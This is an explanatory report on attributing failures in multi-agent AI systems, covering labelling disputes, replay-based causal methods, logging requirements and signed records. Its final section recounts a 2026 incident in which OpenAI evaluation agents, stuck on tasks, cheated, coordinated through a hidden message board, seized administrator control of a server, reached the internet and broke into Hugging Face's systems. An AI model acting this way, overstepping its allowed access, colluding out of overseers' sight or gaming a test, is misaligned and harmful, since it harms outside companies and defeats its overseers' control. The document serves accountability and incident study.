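All these scores depend on the labels. For TraceElephant, three people who had each spent at least a year building or debugging such systems first labelled traces independently. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for agent labels and 0.64 for step labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, treated 0.667 as the lowest value that could support even tentative conclusions, so the initial agreement on steps was slightly below his minimum. Chen and colleagues also write that they divided the traces evenly among the three annotators, so it is unclear how many traces more than one person labelled in that round.

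The annotators then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, so the final labels are unanimous. Before the discussion, though, annotators with relevant experience and the complete trace had often chosen different steps. A method that disagrees with the final label may sometimes match an annotator's original choice.

Finding the failed step is difficult partly because of how it is defined. In TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest step *t* after which every feasible continuation fails, and the responsible agent as the one that acted at that step. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 5 and a verifier fails to catch it at step 7. Under this definition the verifier is responsible, because the run was recoverable until step 7.

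Who&When defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Here that is step 5, where an agent invented the fact, so that agent is at fault under this definition. The same complete trace gives two different answers, each correct under its own definition. Suppose that in the order for 500 units, Firm A's planning agent wrote the wrong figure and Firm C's tool should have flagged unusually large orders but didn't. Firm C would prefer the Who&When definition and Firm A the TraceElephant one, and more logging would not settle which definition is right.

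Many failures may have no decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) replayed 596 failed runs of an agent that served simulated airline and shop customers. They looked for the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 runs, or 11.1%, had such a change. In most of the others the agent gave up, and the point where it stopped was labeled the decisive step by convention.

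Such conventions can inflate a score. On several sets of runs that Naagarajan and Streif examined, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. On the Captain-Agent logs in Who&When, always naming the first step is right 15.9% of the time, which beats the lowest published result of 12.5%. Naagarajan and Streif also cite a separate collection of 143 traces in which annotators marked about four errors per trace on average, and more than one error in 81.1% of traces. Labeling a single decisive step therefore often means choosing among several candidates.

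### Scores in late 2026

Researchers have since raised the scores, mostly by changing how a model reads the trace. Error-propagation methods follow a mistake through the run instead of judging each step separately. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) begin at the step where the failure became visible. A language model maps which earlier steps each step took information from and follows those links backwards. It then reads forwards and marks where an agent introduced, passed on or corrected an error. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat the same fruitless action.

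This leaves at most four candidate steps. For each one, the model judges, without rerunning the system, whether correcting the step would have made the run succeed. The two kinds of search complement each other. When Liao and colleagues removed the search for loops, the step score on the Captain-Agent logs fell from 50.0% to 33.3%.

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) selects the steps that fed into the final result by following handoffs between agents and distinctive numbers or phrases that recur in the log. A model then reads those steps in detail, along with a short overview of the rest, and answers in a single call. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) passes the trace through the model Qwen3.5-27B and trains a small network to rank the steps from the model's internal activations, so the model doesn't have to write an answer.

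| Method | Model | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | Who&When, Captain-Agent | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | Who&When, Magentic-One | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Luo and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Who&When, all | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Luo and colleagues | GLM-5.3-Flash | Who&When, all | 66.3% | 46.7% |
| Luo and colleagues | GLM-5.3-Flash | LongRCA | 52.3% | 23.6% |
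| Jin and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B | TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | not reported | 35.7% |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B | TraceElephant, Magentic-One | not reported | 27.0% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because Luo and colleagues gave their models the correct answers to the Who&When tasks, while Liao and colleagues did not. On LongRCA, a newer benchmark of 1,140 traces that average 156 steps, the best method named the exact step in fewer than a quarter of runs and came within five steps of the label in 36.2%.

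A newer model did not guarantee a better score. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-397B or GLM-4.7 in place of GPT-4o, Liao and colleagues' method found the right step in about 40% of the Captain-Agent logs and 25% to 29% of the Magentic-One logs. How the evidence is organised matters a great deal, even with a strong model. In tests by Luo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 28.3% of the failed steps in Who&When when it read each log in a single prompt, and 46.2% when it used their method of selecting steps.

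*VERSE* (2026) avoids disputed labels by planting one known fault in each of 1,354 traces. Its model identified the exact step 36.9% of the time and came within one step 57.3% of the time. Its first choice for the type of fault was correct in 62.0% of cases.

The highest scores came from training on other runs from the same benchmark. Trained this way, Jin and colleagues' network reached 84.1% on one benchmark and 91.4% on another. Some of that gain may come from learning where each benchmark's annotators tend to place the label. Firm A could not count on such scores for its purchasing agent unless it had a large set of its own labeled failures.

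### What survives when the log is missing

All of these methods need a log. *Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, argues that agents should be auditable and supports this with three sets of measurements, one of which concerns runs whose logs are gone.

Agent Audit, a program that scans source code, reported 617 security weaknesses in six open-source agent projects, including SWE-Agent, and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. Nian and colleagues infer that projects without basic security are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the scan did not examine any records.

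Aegis is a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against a set of rules and writes a signed record of the arguments, the result and the decision. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call across 1,000 calls, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so an operator can hardly argue that good records would slow its agents down. Aegis also stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its records identify the program that made each call but not the full chain of people and agents behind it.

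For missing logs, Nian and colleagues draw on a method called implicit execution tracing, which Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, introduced in March. It hides each agent's identity in the text that the agent writes. Every agent has a secret key, which slightly shifts the probabilities of the tokens (words or parts of words) that the model chooses next. A reader notices nothing, but an auditor with a list of the keys can test the text against each one. The auditor's score for agent *a* at position *t* is an average over a window of *w* tokens:

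*f*(*t*, *a*) = (1/*w*) × [*x*<sub>t</sub>(*a*) + … + *x*<sub>t+w−1</sub>(*a*)]

Here *x*<sub>j</sub>(*a*) measures how well token *j* fits the key of agent *a*. The auditor marks a boundary wherever the best-scoring agent's lead changes sharply, then assigns each stretch of text to the agent with the best score.

In conversations among four to six agents, the hidden signal matched 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent. The researchers then removed the agents' names from the Who&When logs and asked a model which agent had caused each failure. Without the signal, three ways of reading the log scored 35.2% to 54.3% when the names were included and 0% to 4.2% when they were removed. With the signal but no names, they scored 21.5% to 24.5%, so more than three quarters of the answers were still wrong.

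The method would do little for Firm A. An order is a part number and a quantity, which is too short for a signal the auditor has to average over many tokens. The firm would also need to control how the model picks its words, which customers who rent a model over the internet usually can't do. The researchers assume that all the agents cooperate, and they don't address forgery. They also warn that heavy rewriting weakens the signal.

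### From a developer's trace to a dispute

Inputs also matter in a dispute, because their importance depends on what the record contains, not on who reads it. If Firm A kept only names and times, the tests by Zhu and Pu suggest that even a strong model will find the visible symptom but miss its origin.

TraceElephant's scores do not carry over to accountability disputes. Its traces come from public benchmark tasks, the researchers' own relay logged the calls, and no party had a motive to withhold or alter anything. Firm A would have such a motive, and if it had changed 500 to 50 in its log, even a reader with perfect attribution skills would have blamed Firm C. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) note that earlier work on trace analysis mainly serves developers who are debugging, rather than the people an agent's actions affect.

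The benchmarks also start from an agreed failure and usually provide the correct answer. Firm B might say that nothing failed, since it received an order for 500 units and shipped 500. When Chen and colleagues withheld the correct answers, their default method's step score fell from 30.3% to 26.1%.

These tests largely leave out outside companies as possible sources of a failure. TraceElephant stores a tool's reply inside the step of the agent that called it, and Luo and colleagues do the same and choose only among the agents' own decisions. If Firm C's tool read an order for 50 as 50 packs of ten, a method built this way could name the agent that placed the order but not the tool.

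A wrong accusation also does more harm between firms than inside one, where an engineer who looks at the wrong step loses an hour. Zhu and Pu tested whether models would avoid naming an origin when the evidence was inconclusive. They built pairs of runs that had different origins but looked identical in the visible trace, and told the models to answer "insufficient evidence" in such cases. On the more detailed of these traces, Claude Opus 5 still named a single origin 12.5% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 44.4% and GPT-5.5 87.5%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max did so every time.

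An instruction to first rule out alternative origins reduced the rate to 0% for Claude Opus 5, 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 38.9% for GPT-5.5, but did not change it for the other two models. It also raised the share of answerable cases that GPT-5.6 Sol declined to answer from 24.3% to 34.0%. An arbitrator who gave Firm A's log to one of the less cautious models could get a confident verdict against either firm, even though the evidence fits both equally well.

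## A proposed specification for replaying an agent's run

A trace shows which steps came before the order for 500 units, but not which of them caused it. Suppose Firm A's agent checked the stock, searched supplier reviews and then placed the order. The search would appear in this run's trace and probably also in the traces of runs that went well. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a person or model who only reads a finished transcript can't tell a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it.

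They want an experiment instead, in which an investigator restores the run to its state just before the suspected step, changes one thing and lets the same agent continue. The short replays that slightly raised Chen and colleagues' scores on TraceElephant were a limited form of this. If Firm A's agent orders 50 units after the stock figure is corrected, the wrong figure probably caused the original order. This isn't certain because a language model's output is partly random, so the agent might have ordered 50 on a second attempt even with the wrong figure.

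### Redrawing a step

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) handles this randomness by replaying a step many times and comparing the share of bad outcomes. In its example, a customer-support agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call issued the harmful refund, but the agent had decided on it one step earlier.

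Shah defines five operations that an investigator can apply to a step: sample the same model's choice again, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history that the model sees, and switch to another model from that step on. Resampling is the basic operation because it varies only the random draw.

When an investigator redraws an early step, all the later steps also run again with new random choices. An irrelevant early step can therefore seem to matter only because the decisive step after it was run again. To avoid this, Shah picks the latest step whose measured effect is still clearly different from zero. He calls this the point of commitment, after which a different choice no longer rescues the run. For failures that need two steps to go wrong together, he divides the blame with Shapley values, a method from game theory. In an artificial example with two equally responsible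 steps and one irrelevant step, the values were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0.

### Three measures of a step's effect

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) adopts Shah's operations and works out what a record must contain to support them. The September draft first separates three quantities. Each is the average outcome after redrawing a step, minus the outcome of the recorded run.

- The marginal total effect lets every later step choose again with fresh randomness. This is what Shah measures.
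- The common-random-numbers total effect gives every later step the same random numbers that it used in the recorded run. Later steps can still change, but only because the redrawn step changed.
- The direct effect forces every later step to repeat its recorded action, so it leaves out any influence that passes through later steps.

Mahale compares them on an invented chain of four steps, each of which produces 0 or 1:

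```
a0 = 0 or 1 with equal chance      (no influence on the outcome)
a1 = 0 or 1 with equal chance      (the decisive retrieval)
a2 = 0 or 1 with equal chance      (no influence on the outcome)
a3 = a1 if u3 < q, otherwise 1 - a1  (the tool call)
y  = w × a1 + (1 - w) × a3           (the outcome)
```

In Firm A's run, the retrieval would be the stock lookup and the tool call would be the order. The random number *u*<sub>3</sub> lies between 0 and 1, so with *q* = 0.9 the tool call follows the retrieval nine times in ten. With *w* = 0.5, the retrieval and the tool call contribute equally to the outcome. In the recorded run the four steps produced 0, 1, 1 and 1, and *u*<sub>3</sub> was 0.770, so the outcome was 1.

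Redrawing the retrieval has a marginal effect of −0.50. The new retrieval is 0 or 1 with equal chance and the tool call mostly follows it, so the average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5. Redrawing step 0 has the same marginal effect, even though step 0 influences nothing, because the retrieval then runs again with fresh randomness.

With the recorded random numbers, redrawing step 0 leaves the retrieval and the tool call at 1, so the effect is 0. If redrawing the retrieval leaves it at 1, the outcome is 1. If the retrieval becomes 0, the tool call also becomes 0 because 0.770 is below 0.9, and the outcome becomes 0 too. The average outcome is 0.5, and the effect is −0.50.

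| Step | Marginal total effect | Common-random-numbers total effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no influence | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, decisive retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 2, no influence | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Mahale proves that steps 0 and 1 have the same marginal effect on every run of this chain. No cut-off on the size of that effect could separate them, so Shah needs an extra rule. The direct effect shows that half of the retrieval's influence passes through the tool call, but this figure is less secure because it assumes that the tool call could stay at 1 while the retrieval was 0, which would happen only one time in ten.

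### When the decisive step scores zero

Using common random numbers can also hide a step's influence. On about one run in ten, *u*<sub>3</sub> is 0.9 or more and the tool call does the opposite of the retrieval. The outcome is then 0.5 × *a*<sub>1</sub> + 0.5 × (1 − *a*<sub>1</sub>), which is 0.5 whatever the retrieval returned. The retrieval, which is the decisive step, therefore scores zero, the same as the two steps with no influence, even though its direct effect on those runs is still 0.25 in size.

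The one-in-ten figure comes from how Mahale built the chain. The two contributions cancel only when they are exactly equal, which never happened at the five other values of *w* that Mahale tried. Mahale kept *w* = 0.5 as the worst case and has no estimate of how often cancellation occurs in real systems. Even so, a zero from a single run doesn't show that a step was harmless, so Firm A could not use one to defend its stock lookup.

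The measured effect can also be zero because the redraw never changed the action. Suppose the model writes 500 every time it sees the wrong stock figure. Every redraw of the order then gives 500, so the measured effect is zero even though the order mattered. Mahale therefore wants investigators to report how often the redraw changed the action. Forcing the agent to order 50 instead, which is another of Shah's operations, would reveal the effect.

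### Two rules and two culprits

Mahale ran both approaches on 60 draws of the chain. Shah's rule picked the tool call every time. The common-random-numbers effect was largest for the retrieval on 52 draws and for the tool call on the other eight, so the two approaches picked different steps on 52 draws.

Mahale does not conclude that either method is wrong, because Shah's rule identifies the point where the outcome became inevitable, while Mahale's measure identifies the step whose own action made the difference. Under a contract, this difference could decide who pays. If the tool call ran at Firm C and the retrieval at Firm A, Firm A would want to file the result of Shah's rule and Firm C the result of Mahale's, and both results could be calculated correctly from the same complete record.

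A party that files only one answer therefore has to say which question it answered, and a reader should ask whether the party chose that question before or after seeing the result. Replay replaces a reader's judgement with an experiment, but somebody still has to decide what to measure, as with the labels in Who&When and TraceElephant.

### What the record must contain

Mahale's specification has twelve requirements, grouped into four cumulative levels. Mahale wrote it with the EU's AI Act in mind. Lawmakers have postponed the Act's logging duty for most high-risk systems to December 2027.

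| Level | What the record makes possible | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | General monitoring | Technical documentation, plus logs as detailed as the company chooses |
| L1 | Putting the steps behind a decision in order | Run ID, step number and source of each step's input; type of step; inputs and outputs; a fixed rule for scoring the outcome that doesn't use a model |
| L2 | Replaying a step with a different action | The key behind every random choice; the model's probabilities at each choice; model version, software and hardware; which tools have effects that nobody can undo; the outside data that each tool read, and when |
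| L3 | An attribution that an opponent can challenge | Logs kept as long as the documentation; one firm answerable for the whole run, or a shared key that joins the firms' records; the direction of each effect and the number of cases where a measure was undefined |

Mahale says that most monitoring software already delivers L1. For agent traces that is true only if the operator has turned content capture on.

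The move from L1 to L2 matters most. Mahale wants each random choice to depend only on the run, the step and the repetition number. If a program draws random numbers one after another, a replay that makes one extra call uses different numbers from then on, and the measured effect becomes the marginal one instead of the common-random-numbers one, without any warning. Meeting this requirement takes no extra work if engineers plan for it, but they can't add it to a run that has already happened.

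Storing the model's probabilities is the most demanding requirement. A model picks each word by comparing a random number with the probabilities of all possible words. Changing the context shifts those probabilities, so the same random number may select a different word. A better procedure makes the replay pick the same word as the original run as often as possible, but it needs both runs' probabilities. In simulations where the two sets of probabilities differed by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, that procedure picked the same word 82% of the time. Reusing the random number did so between 0.4% and 63% of the time, depending mainly on vocabulary size. Mahale has not tried either procedure on an actual language model.

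Tools with irreversible effects are hard for Firm A to replay, because repeating the order for real would buy more parts. Shah leaves such tools out and works with imitations. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that stored replies are not enough, because the agent may ask something different the second time. If the agent orders 50 in the replay, the stored confirmation of 500 no longer matches. Firm A would need a working copy of Firm C's tool, including any conversion into packs, and only Firm C could supply that.

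No company has yet tried to meet the specification, and Mahale's cost estimates come from reasoning, not measurement. Mahale planned to test whether today's monitoring records can be used to identify the same steps as replay. The test would have ranked steps by how long they took, how much text they produced and whether they were the final action, then compared those rankings with the causal ranking from replay. It needed a live regulated system, and none was available, so Mahale published the plan without results.

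### What the host of a model can hand over

Many operators rent a model hosted on another company's servers, so the operator and the host each hold only some of the fields a replay needs.

| Field | Who has it | What an outsider could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Exact context sent to the model | Firm A | All of it, if Firm A captured content |
| Tool results | Firm A, and Firm C for what happened inside its tool | All of them, if both firms kept them |
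| Model version | The host | The version's name |
| Seed for the random choices | Firm A, where the host accepts one | The number, but no guarantee that it reproduces the answer |
| Serving software and hardware | The host | Usually no details; OpenAI's guide describes a code that changes when the setup changes |
| Probabilities behind each word | The host | Whatever the host returns |

OpenAI's guide promises only a "best effort" to repeat an answer when a customer sends the same seed. Its identifier for the setup, `system_fingerprint`, lets a customer notice a change but doesn't list the components. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that answers still commonly vary when both the seed and the identifier match. OpenAI may also be withdrawing the seed option. *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, describes it as deprecated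 in one interface and missing from another, though a forum post is weak evidence.

The main technical reason the same prompt can produce different answers is that servers process many customers' requests in batches. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers, which slightly changes the totals. The company sent the same prompt to an open-weight model 1,000 times, at a setting where the model always picks the most likely token, and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 put Richard Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". When the company used arithmetic routines whose results don't depend on the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, these routines took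 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

Operators who run open-weight models themselves can use such routines. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding them to SGLang, a program for serving models. The operator also has to keep the same software and hardware, since a different graphics processor or software version can change the answers again. In a small test by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, a model on their own server reproduced 34 of 34 calls exactly, while a hosted model reproduced none of four. They could not rule out that the hosted service had dropped the seed.

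Controlling the model is not enough to reproduce a run. Without running a language model, Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. When they restored the saved states with the same seed, the continuation differed from the original in 9 of 24 cases at a 5% failure rate and in 20 of 24 at a 20% rate, because the copies didn't record how far the random-number generator had advanced. Once they saved that too, all 24 matched.

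Neither comparing copies nor checking the final score would have exposed the error, because the five copies of each state always agreed and the score never changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore ask anyone who presents a replay to report how often an unchanged replay matches the original run. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) found a similar gap in 71 failed runs of AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Only 42 runs passed their checks for a faithful replay under the declared settings, compared with 68 when the researchers reset the random-number generator before each interaction.

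Without exact replay, an operator can feed recorded answers back to the agent up to a chosen point and run only the rest live. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) uses this method to turn past failures into tests for new code. It worked on all six failures tested, with simulated model calls, and recording added 23 microseconds per call. The replay is exact only where it uses the recorded answers, so *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, treats rerunning an agent on a provider's changing model as a new experiment, not a reproduction. Its companion paper, *NovaFabric* (2026), recommends exact replay for open-weight models and those on an operator's own machines.

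Firm A could still replay a hosted model many times and report how often it ordered 500. But nobody outside the host can hold the random numbers fixed, so Firm A could measure only the marginal effect, which does not distinguish the decisive step from an irrelevant one on Mahale's chain. The host could run a controlled replay itself, but the other firms would then have to trust the host.

### Audita

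*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) combines replay with a signed record. The system is designed for fleets of robots directed by language models, but the method would also suit investigating a disputed purchase. Every message between agents includes its author, its content, a list of the earlier messages it acts on, the change it should bring about, and a digital signature. A recorder seals the messages in batches so that anyone can detect later edits.

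After a harmful outcome, Audita discards messages whose effects never reached that outcome. It then looks for the smallest sets of messages whose removal would have prevented the harm. Each message in a set scores 1 divided by the sum of the set's size and the number of other messages that the test holds fixed. If two agents each sent an order that was enough to cause the harm, each order scores ½. Audita replays the run with each suspected message changed and reports that message as a cause only if the risk of harm falls.

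Exact replay requires open-weight models, fixed seeds, fixed tool versions and running replays one at a time. For hosted models, Audita repeats the replay and reports a confidence interval instead. The final report addresses four questions from negligence law separately: whether an agent had a duty, whether it breached the duty, whether the breach made a difference, and how much harm followed.

Du and Chen compared methods by the gap between reported and true degrees of responsibility, where 0 is perfect. They used a group of agents solving mathematics problems, with faults inserted deliberately, and CulpaBench, their own benchmark of simulated robot accidents. One of the methods replaces a single step at a time, as Shah does. *CausalFlow* (2026) also does this, using corrected steps.

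| Method | Error on mathematics problems | Average error on CulpaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Audita | 0.159 | 0.000 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Language model reading the whole log | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Replacing one step at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 | 0.452 |

Audita assigned no blame in 300 simulated accidents that no agent had caused, while the language models always blamed an agent, although the prompt allowed them to answer "NONE". Forged messages did not change Audita's result, but on an unsigned copy of the record they caused an innocent agent to be blamed in all 450 tests.

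The perfect score on CulpaBench shows that Audita applies its definition of responsibility correctly, but not that a court or an insurer would accept that definition. Du and Chen planted the causes and calculated the true responsibility from the same definition, using separately written code. In the mathematics results, which are closer to practice, Audita's lead over Shapley values was modest. With the smallest model, Shapley values did better, scoring 0.041 against Audita's 0.111 (lower is better).

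Without the list of duties, Audita did no better on the mathematics problems than replacing one step at a time. When Du and Chen changed the standard of duty but not the causal facts, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. Before any dispute, Firms A and C would therefore have to agree on duties, such as whether the ordering tool must flag unusually large orders.

Signed messages take little storage, at 393 bytes each and 118 kilobytes per incident. Computing time roughly doubles with each additional suspect message, from 0.92 seconds for eight to 62 seconds for 14. Audita can analyze only what passes through its recorded channel. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination elsewhere, Audita could no longer account for 0.157 of the responsibility, although it did not shift that share onto anyone else.

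Du and Chen used only open-weight models, so they have not shown how well the version for hosted models works. They also tested a stripped-down version on the Who&When logs, which cannot be replayed. It identified the responsible agent in 40.8% of runs, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for a language model that only read the log.

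## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Researchers who test attribution methods usually have the whole run in one log, but the records of a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, were split between two companies. Hugging Face had records of what an intruder did inside its systems in July 2026 but did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI had transcripts of the agents' runs but did not know that the runs had reached Hugging Face. The companies made the connection on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access.

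OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a known weakness in a program to retrieve hidden data. The company had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what its models could do, and it intended the agents to have no contact with the internet or with one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two outside research groups, estimates that roughly 30% to 40% of the tasks could not be solved by the intended route. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They left messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages, found a way onto the internet, and entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July.

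### Who held which record

At least five parties held evidence of the intrusion, and none of them held all of it.

| Holder | Record | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Transcripts of the agents' runs, with their reasoning; the agents' message board; monitoring alerts | No times for individual actions; saw Hugging Face's systems only through the agents |
| Hugging Face | Logs of its own platform; some agent logs from an outside sandbox | Did not identify the model or its operator |
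| A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company | The outside sandbox, which the agents used as a base | Only what passed through the sandbox |
| A user of a service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1" | An account in which the agents stored files | Only what the agents put there |
| An outside threat-intelligence team | Files from two public repositories | Under nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 |

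Hugging Face's platform logs could not cover what the agents did before they reached the platform. The company knows about that earlier activity because its staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from the outside sandbox while stopping the intrusion, according to the summary reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face therefore had some of the intruder's own logs before it knew who the intruder was.

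The threat-intelligence team had no connection with either company's investigation. Its monitoring had found two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents were leaving files. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that the team catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510 of them, all uploaded between the afternoon of 11 July and the early hours of 12 July. The team describes its material as a narrow slice of the campaign, but it could partly reconstruct the busiest phase command by command.

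### How two investigations became one

OpenAI had warnings before the intrusion. According to its technical report, published on 26 August, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the research network on 27 June. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the software server as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had made the server unavailable, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage, and resumed the evaluations on 7 July with new restrictions. It therefore had a usable record two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, but according to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board at the time.

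Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous agent system had carried out from start to finish, and said that the company had informed law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the agents, and suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards had been bypassed or an open-weight model without safeguards. Neither was right, because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released.

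OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data.

OpenAI found the link to the Hugging Face intrusion while investigating a different alert. On 19 July, its monitoring flagged unusual activity by agents in its own infrastructure, which OpenAI says played no part in the intrusion. Responders following up on the alert found the Organization 1 account where agents had been storing files, including Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July, they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. It also told OpenAI that its investigation had found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname of OpenAI's software server.

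The hostname was probably the strongest of these matches, because it belonged to a server that OpenAI ran. The credentials were weaker evidence, since two unrelated intruders can obtain the same leaked password. OpenAI's report similarly says the credentials made it "possible" that both companies were investigating the same incident, and treats the hostname and the account as further support.

The two companies had no shared trace identifier to rely on, because an intruder has no reason to pass on trace context. They used ordinary details that each had stored for other purposes.

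The discovery also depended on luck. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) gives a chronology based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. His favourite detail was that OpenAI learned it was responsible only by asking for credentials to be revoked. If the agents had not gone on to attack OpenAI's own systems, there might have been no alert on 19 July and no request the next day. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the company attributed the incident to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

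### What Hugging Face reconstructed

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, is the fullest account from the affected side. The company recovered about 17,600 agent actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The first action took place at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July. Hugging Face built the sequence by matching the agents' logs from the outside sandbox with its own platform logs.

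Hugging Face's companion page, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks it down by day.

| Day | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

The first two days account for 4,914 actions, or 28% of the total, all before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Without the sandbox logs, the company's account would have started near the middle of the attack. The total includes only the actions Hugging Face recovered, and it leaves out most of what happened inside OpenAI, where the agents planned the attack and shared their findings.

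Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days. Because a hosted model's filters may block an investigation, it advises others to have a model ready to run on their own machines before an incident.

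Hugging Face later corrected parts of its account. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates a correction about third parties to 30 July. According to the wording Schneier on Security quoted on 3 August, OpenAI ran the evaluation on its own infrastructure, and ExploitGym's maintainers did not help operate it. The plain-English summary also says that a user of an infrastructure provider, not the provider itself, hosted the outside sandbox. OpenAI's report later identified the provider as Modal and quoted Modal's statement that its platform was not compromised.

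The correction matters because ExploitGym's name appears throughout the evidence. The agents were taking its test, and a hurried reader of the logs could think ExploitGym was responsible. Hugging Face also clarified that the recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents were inside its infrastructure for only part of that time, from 11 to 13 July.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's version of events, so it is not fully independent of OpenAI's. Their agreement on a date or a sequence is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent sources. The matches of 20 July are stronger confirmation because each company had found the credentials, the hostname and the account before they compared findings.

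### What OpenAI gave the outside investigators

After the link became public, OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff members and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They published their report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own.

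Their evidence came in three deliveries.

| Delivery | Contents | How much it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the first visit | About 80 selected transcripts; about 150,000 reconstructed entries from the message board | Not measured |
| Later in the first visit | About 200 more selected transcripts; a full export of 1.2 million board entries | With the first delivery, roughly 30% of agent activity |
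| Third visit | 1,196 transcripts, found by a search for the board's name | With the earlier deliveries, a bit over 90% of board activity |

The final collection had about 1,300 transcripts, because the deliveries overlapped. The 1.2 million board entries were mostly file fragments. Once reassembled, they came to more than 70,000 distinct messages and files.

The middle row shows how a large record can mislead. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domains. On the second visit, the investigators tested this collection by picking 100 board messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then repeated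 the test with about 300 attack messages and traced 25%. Allowing for missed matches, it estimated the true share at roughly 30%.

METR had asked for a broader collection on 3 August. OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing one because assembling the rest would have taken substantial time. The investigators agreed on the condition that they could describe the gap. OpenAI changed course after the test and invited them back.

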